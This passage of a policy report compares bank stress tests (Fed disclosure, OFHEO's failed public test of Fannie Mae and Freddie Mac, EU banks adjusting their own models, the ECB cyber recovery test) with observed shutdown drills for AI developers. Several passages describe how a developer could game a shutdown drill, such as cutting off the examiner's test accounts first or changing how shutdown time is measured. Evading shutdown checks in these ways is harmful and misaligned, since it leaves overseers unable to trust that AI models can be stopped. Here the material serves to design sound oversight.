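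The one-sided comments Barr describes reduce this benefit but don't remove it. Academics and financial analysts can report mistakes that favour banks, though they have less to gain than banks do from reading hundreds of pages of equations. A regulator could pay independent researchers to look for such mistakes.

#### Fewer surprises

Disclosure also helps a bank plan. A bank that can calculate how a new line of business would affect its buffer is less likely to get an unexpected result and have to change its dividends or lending. This benefit is separate from less volatile requirements, though the Fed's supporters often mention the two together. A bank could predict a large increase in its requirement perfectly and still have to find the capital. Averaging results over two years makes requirements steadier, and the Fed could have introduced that while keeping its models secret.

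Uncertainty can also make banks too cautious, like the bank in the example that would lose $400 by failing. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks made fewer mortgage loans when they were unsure how regulators would treat certain mortgages. But that study concerned uncertainty about a new rule, and banks may respond differently to a test they have taken every year for over a decade.

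### How serious is gaming?

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and supported the changes, calls fears of gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated" and argues that the Fed can keep its test up to date while taking comments. Under the proposals, the Fed could make small model changes without seeking comments first. But a dangerous new kind of lending might require a large change, and the Fed's staff acknowledged that consultation could delay such changes while risks grew.

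The extent of gaming is unknown. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but included no estimate of how much. Banks saw the models and the draft scenario early for the 2026 test, and the published totals show no large-scale gaming. This is only weak evidence, because short-term trades might not show up in those totals.

Barr's strongest practical argument may be that disclosure is hard to reverse. The Fed can publish a secret model at any time, but once banks have read it, the Fed can restore secrecy only by changing the model substantially. He would have asked for comments on whether to disclose before releasing the details. His opponents could reply that banks had complained about secrecy for years and that another round of consultation would have prolonged an unfair system.

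Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reported that Barr also proposed a change that would avoid much of the conflict, which was to separate capital requirements from test results and tailor the requirements more closely to each bank. Tarullo had similarly suggested that supervisors might replace the test's automatic capital charge with their own judgement. Banks would have less to gain from a good result and less reason to demand the formula. But they would depend more on supervisors' discretion, which they may find even harder to predict or challenge.

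### Should the results be public?

Publishing results raises different questions, because by then the bank can't change what the test measured. The law that made the Fed's tests permanent also requires the Fed to publish a summary of the results. The Fed's staff argue that this information helps investors and lenders judge how risky a bank is and press it to improve.

Publication can also do harm by preventing banks from sharing risk, as Goldstein and Leitner (2018) showed in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. Suppose that 20 banks each need $100 to pay their debts. Ten have assets worth $130 and ten have assets worth $80, but nobody, including the banks, knows which are which. If they pool their assets, each gets $105 and survives. If the regulator first announces which banks are weak, the strong ones have no reason to share, and the ten weak ones fail. Economists call this loss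 of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

In other cases, banks can share risk only if the regulator reveals some information about them. If the strong banks' assets are worth $110 instead, the average is $95, and pooling would ruin all 20 banks. The regulator could name five of the weak banks and exclude them from the pool. The other 15 would then average exactly $100 and survive.

The Treasury's promise of capital reduced this danger in 2009. A regulator without such a remedy has a better reason to delay publication.

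### Keeping only part of the test secret

A regulator can publish its method and the range of possible scenarios, then keep the chosen scenario secret until the test. The firm knows how the regulator will judge it but has to prepare for the whole range. Economic theory gives this approach some support. Leitner and Williams cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on when an employer can do better by choosing at random between two ways of rewarding a worker. They also cite a counterexample by Lazear, in which announcing what an inspector will check can work better when people respond little to penalties, presumably because a small risk of being caught anywhere would not change their behaviour.

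Hiding the exact scenario achieves little if the range of permitted scenarios is narrow, for example if each one is a similar recession with a different unemployment rate. The Fed had long published guides for how it sets unemployment and house prices in its stress test scenarios, and in 2025 it proposed guides for seven more variables, including share prices and interest rates. Fed Governor Michael Barr objected that tighter limits would make the test easier to game and less able to explore unusual risks.

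Another compromise is to publish sample results, as the Fed did in 2019 when it showed how its models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that too many banks might copy these portfolios because their scores are known. A regulator could also give a firm information about its own result privately. This would help the firm correct mistakes, but outside researchers could not check the regulator's work.

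Finally, the regulator can publish everything after use. Outsiders can then check whether the test was fair, and the firm can't use the information to prepare for that test. But regulators reuse their models. The Fed's results for 2013 predicted those for 2014 very well, so an old model can be almost as useful to a bank as the current one. Publishing after use works better for scenarios than for models, because regulators can replace scenarios more easily.

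### Which arguments apply to a drill?

Several of these arguments depend on how a stress test sets capital requirements. The Fed's model projects a loss for each type of loan, which determines how much capital a bank needs to make that loan. A bank that knows these projections can choose loans that look safer than they are. In an observed shutdown, an examiner measures how long the developer takes to stop its AI model, so the developer has no similar projections to exploit. The arguments about volatile capital requirements and about banks buying the same assets do not apply either.

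Much of the scoring in a drill can therefore be public. If a developer knows that it must stop a model within 30 minutes, the honest way to prepare is to become faster. It should also know in advance what happens if it fails, particularly if the regulator could fine it or delay a release. Any test with penalties should be fair and should not make developers too cautious. A developer that would lose months of revenue by failing might avoid useful products that are hard to shut down, even if their benefits outweigh their risks.

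It is still useful to keep secret the date, the fault that starts the exercise and the places where the examiner checks. If the developer knows which test accounts belong to the examiner, it can cut those off first, so that the timer stops while customers still have access. It can also rehearse for a known fault or put its best staff on duty for a known date. The regulator can change all of these details before the next exercise, unlike the equations in a bank model, so publishing them after an exercise gives developers little help with the next one.

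The Hirshleifer effect, in which disclosure can stop banks from sharing financial risk, gives little reason to hide a developer's failure, since AI companies don't pool their ability to shut down models. Security is a better reason for a short delay, because a detailed account of a broken shutdown procedure could help an attacker. The regulator might publish the failure at once and the technical details after the developer has fixed the procedure.

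## The published stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Between 2002 and 2008, a US regulator used a stress test with a public scenario and scoring model to set capital requirements for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. By their reported figures, both companies passed in all 24 quarters. The government took them over in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion to support them. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, a 2015 paper by the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen, re-ran part of the test to find out why it had missed the danger.

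Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee securities backed by mortgages, so they bear the loss when a borrower defaults. They also buy mortgages as investments, but they don't lend to home buyers. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. They could borrow cheaply because investors expected the government to pay the companies' debts, though it had no legal duty to do so.

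### How the test worked

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and set two capital requirements for them. One was a minimum of 2.5% of their assets plus 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed but did not own. The other, based on a stress test, required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large interest rate changes, plus 30% more to cover failures of management and operations.

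Congress set much of the scenario by law. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2001), the regulation that contains the test, explains that Congress specified one path of rising interest rates and one of falling rates, and that the worse result counted. For mortgage losses, OFHEO had to find the worst regional experience lasting at least two years. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Over ten years, 14.9% of these loans defaulted, with an average loss of 63.3% on each default, so total losses came to 9.4% of the money lent. OFHEO took its house prices from roughly the same region between 1984 and 1993.

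The scoring model estimated how likely borrowers were to default, repay early or keep paying in each quarter. Features of a loan, such as its age and its size relative to the value of the house, raised or lowered a default score D and an early repayment score P. The chance of default was

e^D ÷ (1 + e^D + e^P)

For example, a loan worth more than 90% of the house's value added 0.233 to D, while a loan worth 60% or less subtracted 1.150. The difference is 1.383, and e^1.383 is about 4, so in the model the larger loan was about four times as likely to default as an otherwise identical smaller one. OFHEO projected the losses from defaults and subtracted the fees the companies earned for their guarantees to work out how much capital the loans needed.

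The law also required OFHEO to describe the test precisely enough for anyone with the right data to run it. "The model can't be a black box," OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999. The agency took almost a decade to finish the regulation, which included every equation and parameter.

### Passing until the takeover

OFHEO (2002) presented the first results as a success for a "state-of-the-art capital standard". The table shows those results and the last three, in billions of dollars.

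| Date | Fannie Mae: required | Fannie Mae: held | Freddie Mac: required | Freddie Mac: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2002 | 20.2 | 26.3 | 5.7 | 21.4 |
| December 31, 2007 | 24.7 | 48.7 | 14.1 | 40.9 |
| March 31, 2008 | 23.1 | 47.7 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| June 30, 2008 | 36.3 | 55.6 | 20.1 | 42.9 |

Fannie Mae's requirement fell in early 2008 even though its projected mortgage losses were rising. OFHEO (2008) attributed this mainly to lower administrative expenses and a dividend cut. Freddie Mac's requirement then fell by about $6 billion in the last quarter before the takeover.

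The results also depended on the companies' own accounts. OFHEO forced Fannie Mae to correct its accounts in 2005, and the corrected figures showed that its capital in 2003 had been almost exactly equal to the stress test requirement.

On July 10, 2008, OFHEO's director, James Lockhart, still described both companies as "adequately capitalized" (OFHEO, 2008). By September he was running its successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). FHFA announced that he had used his discretion to classify both companies as undercapitalized as of June 30, although they had met every requirement on that date. He cited falling markets, worsening credit risk and the companies' inability to raise capital on normal terms.

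### Re-running the test with newer data

Frame and colleagues focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They did not have OFHEO's loan records, so they used a commercial database that identifies loans owned or guaranteed by the two companies. When they fitted OFHEO's equations to loans from 1994 to 2000, they got parameters close to the published ones, which suggests the database was a reasonable substitute.

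They compared three versions of the default model:

- the original, which OFHEO had estimated from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated
- a re-estimated version with the same variables, updated every quarter from the previous seven years of data
- an expanded version, also updated every quarter, which added borrowers' credit scores, whether lenders had fully documented their finances, local unemployment and county house prices.

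In the first comparison, each version used the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. Any error therefore came from the model's predictions of borrowers' behavior, not from a failure to foresee the housing crash.

The original model badly underpredicted defaults. The actual two-year default rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and rose to 2.5% in 2008, while the model's forecast stayed near 0.5%. An earlier version of the study, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, shows that the forecasts were already too low before the crash. Between 2000 and 2006, actual defaults averaged about 1.5 times the forecast for the next quarter. Defaults were so rare in those years that the error had little effect, but OFHEO could have found it by comparing its forecasts with actual defaults.

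Re-estimating the model cut its errors after 2006 by about half. The original parameters implied that a loan above 90% of the house's value was four times as likely to default as one at or below 60%. By the end of 2008, the data implied that it was 16 times as likely.

The expanded version predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but overpredicted defaults from 2008 to 2010. County house prices and unemployment changed the forecast of total defaults the most. Credit scores and documentation barely changed it, though credit scores helped identify which borrowers would default.

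### How much did each fault matter?

Frame and colleagues then put the three versions through OFHEO's ten-year test. The table gives the estimated loss per $100 of mortgages in the quarter of the takeover, and the date the loss first exceeded the simple minimum of $0.45.

| Model | Loss at takeover, OFHEO's house prices | Above the minimum, OFHEO's house prices | Above the minimum, actual house prices |
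|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.51 | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated | $1.70 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Expanded | $3.70 | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

New parameters alone would have made the warning come three quarters earlier. The added variables more than doubled the estimated loss at the takeover but did little to make the warning earlier. Some of that extra loss may be overstated, since the expanded model predicted too many defaults in 2008.

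The house-price path mattered about as much as the old parameters. In OFHEO's scenario, prices fell 11% from their peak, compared with almost 18% in the real crash. They also rose 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are especially likely to default, whereas in the real crash they had fallen 9% by that point. Frame and colleagues criticise this gentle start, but they don't blame OFHEO for failing to imagine a national fall without precedent in the available data.

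These estimates cover only the credit risk on one type of mortgage. They also leave out fixed adjustments that OFHEO made to match the losses in its four chosen states, because the economists lacked the data to update them. A real regulator might have received the warning later than the table suggests. The study dates each default to the borrower's last payment, but OFHEO assumed that a foreclosure took 17 months from that payment. If the re-estimated models used defaults dated by last payment, they relied on information that nobody had at the time.

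Shutdown exercises for AI developers involve less calculation, but their pass marks can go out of date too. Suppose a regulator allows 30 minutes for a shutdown because agents would need an hour to do serious damage. If newer agents need only 10 minutes, a developer could still pass the test while shutting them down too late to prevent the damage.

### The loans that were not in the test

Even in the expanded model, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac looked healthy until house prices were about to fall. Taken literally, the model's results meant that the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital if it had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

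Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed because the test counted only mortgages already on their books and those they had promised to buy. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them, even with better equations.

Congress at first required the test to leave out new business. According to GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, OFHEO could add it from September 2005, four years after issuing the rule. GAO advised against doing so in 2002, because any guess about future loans would be speculative and would complicate an already complex model. The objection is fair, but leaving new loans out amounted to assuming that they would cause no losses.

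A shutdown drill that covers only the products in service that day has the same gap, because the developer might connect its model to thousands of new business customers the following month. An examiner could ask for another drill after a large launch, which is easier than predicting ten years of mortgage lending.

### Why might a published test go out of date?

Changing a published test may require a new regulation. OFHEO had to propose changes to its test, invite comments and publish the final version. The study shows that OFHEO never re-estimated the default model, but the economists only infer that this procedure was a reason. In 2002 OFHEO had promised that the rule would "evolve", and it did amend other parts. It proposed one set of changes in the Federal Register (2001) on December 18, 2001, and adopted amendments about three months later, on March 15, 2002. OFHEO (2003) amended the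 rule again the following February. The procedure was therefore slow but usable, at least for technical changes. New default parameters could have met much more resistance because they could have raised the companies' capital requirements.

Firms can also use a published model to find risks that it underestimates. In 2013, Frame and colleagues wrote that disclosure had let the companies "manage to the stress test" and take on loans that the model handled badly, such as those to people with weak credit histories. In their 2015 version, they wrote only that the test would have allowed this.

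The data give the idea limited support. The tenth-percentile credit score among borrowers with new loans fell modestly, from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007, and adding credit scores to the model hardly changed its forecast of total defaults. For most of the period, the simple minimum was also higher than the stress test result, so the companies had little to gain from lowering that result.

There is better evidence that the companies adapted to the interest rate part of the test. OFHEO reported approvingly that they had been managing their activities to meet the rule since it was proposed in 1999. In those three years, the face value of derivatives, contracts the companies could use to protect themselves against interest rate changes, rose by 172% at Fannie Mae and 248% at Freddie Mac. This may have been a real reduction in risk, but it did not protect them against mortgage defaults. Of the $232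 billion of capital the companies lost between 2008 and 2010, $181 billion came from their guarantees on home loans.

A run of passes may also discourage people from questioning a test. In 2002, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in a paper for a Fannie Mae series that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. The study doesn't measure whether such confidence changed anyone's decisions. Lockhart's statement in July 2008 is weak evidence that it did, because he was referring to the simple minimum, which the companies also met, rather than to the stress test.

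### Was publication the fault?

The rival explanation is that OFHEO failed because it neglected its model, and that publishing the model was harmless. The re-estimation results fit this well. With the same old parameters, a secret model would have underpredicted defaults just as badly, and updating the parameters would have improved the predictions even though the model was public.

Political weakness could also explain the neglect. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in the agency's initial 2005 budget would have withheld money until its director was replaced. OFHEO might have hesitated to raise requirements even if its model had been secret, because the companies would still have seen the results.

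Publication could still have made matters worse, because the companies could calculate what any proposed change would cost them and lobby against it before it took effect. Frame and colleagues also argue that the duty to make the test reproducible turned it into a compliance exercise and weakened OFHEO's incentive to improve it. This is plausible, but the study had no secret test of the same companies to compare against, so it can't separate the effect of publication from the effects of lobbying or neglect.

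Publication also helped less than it could have, because the companies did not release data on individual loans at the time. Outsiders had the equations but could not easily check the forecasts against real defaults.

The evidence that neglect undermined the test is therefore much stronger than the evidence that publication did, and this episode only modestly supports the general case for secrecy. Roland (2015) reported in *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds* that James McAndrews, research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, saw lessons in the study for bank tests. The Fed's 2026 rules keep some of the delay that OFHEO faced because material model changes need public comment, but the yearly consultation on scenarios at least gives the Fed a regular chance to revise those scenarios.

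In July 2008, a few weeks before the takeover, Congress gave the two companies' regulator more freedom over the test. The U.S. Code now requires the regulator to set capital requirements that keep the companies safe, but no longer prescribes a ten-year scenario. The regulator must still set those requirements by regulation. An AI regulator could publish its pass marks and have them expire after a year unless it justified them again with new evidence.

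## European bank tests that rely on the banks' own models

OFHEO and the Federal Reserve used their own models to score firms. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates stress tests of the European Union's largest banks, instead has each bank calculate its own losses. A bank can therefore improve its result by taking less risk or by changing the model that measures it.

### How the European test works

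Every bank in the test gets the same hypothetical recession and the same written method. The bank applies the recession to the loans and securities it held on a fixed date and uses its own models to project its capital over three years. As in the Fed's test, the bank's balance sheet is assumed to stay the same size.

The bank then sends its projections to its supervisors. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) explains that the supervisors compare the figures with the output of their own "challenger model" and discuss them with the bank, which can lead to changes before the EBA publishes the results. The EBA calls this approach "constrained bottom-up". The banks produce the initial figures, but the common method limits their choices.

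The Fed applies the same model parameters to every bank, so no bank can adjust them in its own favour. The argument for letting European banks use their own models is that each bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does. Using many models also reduces the risk, raised by Barr in the American debate, that one mistake in the regulator's model will affect every bank.

But banks have a reason to project low losses. In the 2014 test, a bank that fell below the pass mark had to raise capital. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used the results when setting each bank's capital requirement for the following year.

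### Irish banks and Dexia

The European tests first lost credibility in 2010. On July 23 the EBA's predecessor, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), published results for 91 banks. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), seven fell below the pass mark, a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6% (Tier 1 is a slightly broader measure than CET1). Their combined shortfall was only €3.5 billion. Large international banks mostly used their own models, while simpler banks generally used default and loss rates from the European Central Bank (ECB).

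The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests* reports that Ireland's two largest banks passed, Bank of Ireland with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) with €352 million. AIB's figures (AIB, 2010) show how fragile its pass was. In the recession scenario, it projected €9.8 billion of loan losses over two years and only €0.9 billion of income to cover them, a shortfall that would have wiped out its initial €8.5 billion of Tier 1 capital. Yet it finished with €5.3 billion, and its capital ratio rose from 7.0% to 7.2%. A further shock to government bonds lowered the ratio to 6.5%.

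The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that AIB had passed on the assumption that it would raise €7.4 billion, which the Irish regulator had already demanded after its own tougher test. CEBS let banks count share issues and asset sales they had announced before July 1.

On September 30 the Irish central bank told AIB to raise another €3 billion, in a statement reproduced by ForexLive. A state agency was buying property loans from the banks at larger discounts than the regulator had assumed in its own test. In November, Ireland agreed an €85 billion rescue with the EU and the International Monetary Fund, including €35 billion for its banks, according to East & Partners' *Overhaul ordered for Irish banking sector* (2011).

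The central bank retested four banks and announced on March 31, 2011 that they needed €24 billion. AIB's share was €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland's was €5.2 billion, according to the Irish Department of Finance (2011). This time an outside firm, BlackRock Solutions, had independently estimated the loan losses (Central Bank of Ireland, *Financial Measures Programme Report*, 2011).

AIB went from a small surplus to a very large shortfall in eight months. Ireland's crisis had worsened and the central bank had deliberately made the new requirements conservative, so the change doesn't show that AIB had understated its losses in July. AIB had also passed the original test largely because of capital it was counting on raising.

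Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, did much better in the 2011 test, whose results the EBA published on July 15. In the recession scenario its core Tier 1 ratio, a forerunner of the CET1 ratio, fell from 12.1% to 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. Less than 12 weeks after the results came out, the bank was close to collapse, and Belgium paid €4 billion for its Belgian business. Dexia lost €11.6 billion that year, and the French and Belgian governments put in another €5.5 billion in 2012, according to Reuters' *Belgian central bank clears two banks after failing ECB test*.

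The scenario had not included a default by any government. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported that the EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, conceded that the test had failed to reassure markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures". The European Commission defended the test by saying that debt markets had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). Neither explanation involves a fault in Dexia's models. Supervisors running their own model on the same scenario would also have left out a default.

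### Models that changed between tests

Better evidence that banks shade their figures comes from Niepmann and Stebunovs, two Federal Reserve economists who compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. They had no access to the banks' models. But the EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, year and type of loan, so they could estimate how each bank had turned a recession into losses. For a loss rate l, they used the equation

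log(l ÷ (1 − l)) = a + b × F

F summarises a country's growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario. The number a reflects the bank's usual level of losses, and b how sharply its losses respond to the economy. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated a and b separately for the two tests, using the same 50 banks, and then swapped the models. The table shows total projected credit losses in the recession scenarios.

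| Scenario and loans | With the 2014 models | With the 2016 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €254 billion | €387 billion |
| 2016 | €237 billion | €179 billion |

Each set of models projected lower losses in the test the banks had used it for. If the banks had kept their 2014 models in 2016, their projected losses would have been about a third higher.

The banks that the 2016 scenario would have hurt most under their old models tended to change those models in the ways that reduced losses most. This remained true after Niepmann and Stebunovs allowed for changes in how risky the loans were. For a given change in scenario, the reductions were larger in countries where a bank did more of its lending, and so had more to gain.

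A few banks got most of the benefit. The model changes reduced losses by an average of 1.7% of a bank's CET1 capital, excluding the part explained by changes in risk. For the ten banks that gained most, the average was 15%. At a bank with a capital ratio of 12%, that would equal 1.8 percentage points.

Investors seem to have noticed the model changes. In the two days after the EBA published the 2016 results, share prices did better at banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses more. The cost of insuring those banks' debt also appeared to rise, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. If investors had thought the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements, which would let banks pay larger dividends but leave less capital to absorb losses.

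#### Innocent explanations

Improvements in the banks' models were not big enough to explain such large reductions. When Niepmann and Stebunovs fed in actual economic conditions from 2013 to 2016, the two sets of models predicted the banks' real losses about equally well, so the changes didn't make the models less accurate overall either. In a later column, *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) add that the models of weakly capitalised banks tended to get better while those of stronger banks tended to get worse, perhaps because supervisors watched the weaker banks more closely.

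Supervisors may also have asked for some of the changes. Only the final figures are published, so outsiders can't tell which adjustments a bank made on its own and which it negotiated with supervisors.

Estimation error could also explain part of the pattern. To measure the separate effects of the new scenario and the new model, the economists had to estimate what each bank's 2014 model would have projected in 2016. If that estimate was too high, the scenario would look harsher and the model change more generous than they were, even if the bank had done nothing unusual. The share-price evidence is harder to explain this way.

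An earlier study, *Back-testing European stress tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017), was more favourable to the banks. It examined the 2014 test and, according to Niepmann and Stebunovs, found that the tests were informative and not biased towards banks of a particular size or type of ownership. But it did not cover the 2016 test, and a test can help show which banks are riskier while understating the losses of the banks with most to gain from lower estimates.

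### Lower estimates where they save capital

Banks also use their own models to set everyday capital requirements, and researchers can compare those models' estimates for the same borrower. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies Germany after 2007, when new rules let banks use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default for this purpose. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 chose to do so. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years these banks reported default estimates for some loans where the estimate set the capital requirement and others where it didn't.

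Banks' estimates of the same firm's probability of default in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where the estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold, although the probability should be the same whichever bank lends to the firm. The understatement was greatest for loans that looked very safe, where it saved the most capital. In the group with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted within a year. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates for all the loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own estimates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

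The banks could have understated risk unintentionally. Suppose three banks honestly put a firm's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%. The most optimistic bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so it accumulates loans whose risk it has underestimated. Two findings support this explanation. Most of the understatement came from new loans, and estimates for existing customers did not fall significantly when the rules began to apply to them. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, even to the same firm in the same year, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample.

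American data support the same conclusion. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined 14,870 large loans that several banks had made jointly, using estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with little capital reported default probabilities as much as one percentage point lower than banks with ample capital did, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by 33%. Slides for the paper give a smaller maximum effect of 20%.

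Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time and still found that its risk estimates tended to be lower when it had less capital. They made this comparison because some banks might be bolder than others, and so both hold less capital and see less risk. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, as one would expect if the banks used other information to set prices.

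Supervisors can make the same comparison with little effort by asking several banks to estimate the risk of one loan and questioning the lowest estimate. This doesn't reveal the true risk, because all the banks may be too optimistic. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks might start reporting whatever they expect the others to report.

### The EBA takes over part of the calculation

In the 2025 test, supervisors took more control over the calculation of net interest income, the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays. PwC's *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025* describes a plan to move this calculation from the banks to a central platform run by supervisors. The formulas had become so prescriptive that the banks had little left to decide.

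The test covered 64 banks with 75% of the EU banking sector's assets. The EBA (2025) reported that they would lose €547 billion in the scenario and that their combined CET1 ratio would fall by 3.7 percentage points to 12%. The ratio fell less than in the 2023 test, although the recession was about as severe. The EBA attributed the smaller fall to strong income. Supervisors now had more control over the income figures, so banks' optimism is a less likely explanation for this improvement than it would be if the improvement had come from lower projected loan losses.

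The draft method for the 2027 test, published on June 11, 2026, continues in this direction. It covers 63 banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues draft methodology and templates for 2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026). Supervisors will project net interest income and net income from fees and commissions. But the test remains mainly bottom-up, so banks will still project most of their own loan losses, which is where Niepmann and Stebunovs found the suspicious changes.

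Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing all the models themselves. They expect that this would reduce understatement, but that banks would still adapt their lending to whatever the official model measured badly. OFHEO's neglected model is another reason for caution. The European evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a regulator needs a second measurement of its own when the tested firm produces the first.

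An AI developer that times its own shutdown is in much the same position as a European bank that projects its own stress-test losses, because its engineers choose which servers to count and which log entry marks the end. An examiner can check the developer's time by sending requests from its own accounts, but that may not be enough. European supervisors already had a challenger model in 2016, and the banks' projected losses were still lower than their old models would have given. The rules for a drill should therefore settle in advance which time counts if the developer's and the examiner's differ. The examiner could use the later time unless the developer can explain the gap.

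Between drills, the developer may also change how it measures shutdown time. The examiner could then ask for the new drill's result under both methods, much as Niepmann and Stebunovs ran the 2016 scenario through the 2014 models. If the reported time has fallen from 40 minutes to 25 but the old method still gives 38, most of the drop comes from the change in method.

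## Bank tests in which systems are really recovered

In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) had 28 banks restore computer systems after a simulated cyberattack and prove that they had succeeded. This exercise is the closest precedent in banking for an observed shutdown or rollback because, unlike a capital stress test, it required the banks to act.

### What the banks had to do

On January 3, 2024, the ECB launched a cyber resilience stress test for 109 of the euro area's largest banks, which it directly supervises (ECB, 2024). In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. These databases record balances and payments, so a bank could have working computers and still not know how much money each customer had.

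Tuominen (2024), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, explained in *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats* that the ECB did not test prevention because stopping every attack is extremely difficult. The test started after a successful attack, so banks did not have to detect one either.

According to the results the ECB (2024) published on July 26, banks first had to show that they could respond to the attack by activating their crisis plans, informing customers, suppliers and law enforcement, working out which services it affected, and finding workarounds to keep operating. They then had to show that they could recover by restoring backed-up data, coordinating with important suppliers and confirming that the affected systems were running again.

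The standard of proof differed between two groups of banks. All 109 answered a questionnaire and sent supporting documents. The questionnaire had 395 items on matters such as computer systems, governance and contingency plans, according to *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), three of whose six authors are ECB staff. Supervisors flagged answers that looked implausible and graded the weaknesses they found by severity. But for 81 of the banks, the assessment, though thorough, relied on the banks' own statements about what they could do.

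The other 28 banks had to perform an actual recovery test and give the ECB evidence that it had worked. Supervisors also visited them in March and April 2024. This group included every global systemically important bank based in the countries the ECB supervises, and the ECB chose the rest to cover different locations and types of business. The sample was not random, so their results are weak evidence of how many of the other 81 banks could have restored their systems.

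### What did a successful recovery prove?

The ECB's published account doesn't specify whether the banks restored their working systems or separate copies. Abidi and colleagues describe a "live" recovery test, which could mean only that staff carried it out instead of talking it through.

A bank that restores a backup on spare machines learns whether the backup is complete and readable and how long the job takes, but not whether it could reconnect the restored database to all the programs that depend on it while customers were waiting. Restoring over a working database would test that too, but could erase every payment made since the last backup. For most banks, restoring on spare machines would be the sensible choice, though the result would apply only to the copy and not to the working system.

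The banks also supplied the evidence that they had succeeded. Supervisors could question staff and examine records on site, which is a much better check than a questionnaire. The ECB did not say whether its inspectors watched the restoration or arrived afterwards, and it published no recovery times.

Banks had plenty of time to prepare. The ECB's top supervisor announced the test in an interview on March 9, 2023. In July the ECB showed banks a draft method and an outline of the scenario, and gave them until mid-August to comment. In November it told each bank whether it would face the more demanding assessment. The official scenario followed in January 2024. A bank chosen for that assessment therefore had about half a year to work on recovering from this kind of attack.

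Some of that preparation was useful in itself, since a bank that repairs its backups before a test keeps the improvement. But the result is weaker evidence of how the bank would recover from a different kind of attack.

### Findings without names or numbers

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. It told banks to plan for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery objectives (for example, restoring payments within four hours), properly assess their dependence on outside technology suppliers, and estimate their losses better.

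*Latest developments in cyber security* (2024), the consultancy KPMG's account of the lessons for banks, lists the gap between defined and actual recovery times first among areas for improvement.

Several banks showed material weaknesses in their response to the simulated attack, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Claims Journal (2024). The public can't tell how large the problem was. The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) reported that the ECB named no banks and gave few details to avoid helping hackers. That is a weak reason not to publish how many of the 28 banks met their recovery objectives, since a total would not identify any bank.

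Without such figures, outsiders have only the ECB's general verdicts, which differ in tone but could both be accurate. In 2024 the ECB emphasised that banks had room for improvement. In its annual report for 2025, it said the same test had confirmed that banks were "generally well prepared" for recovery, though they needed further efforts in some areas (ECB).

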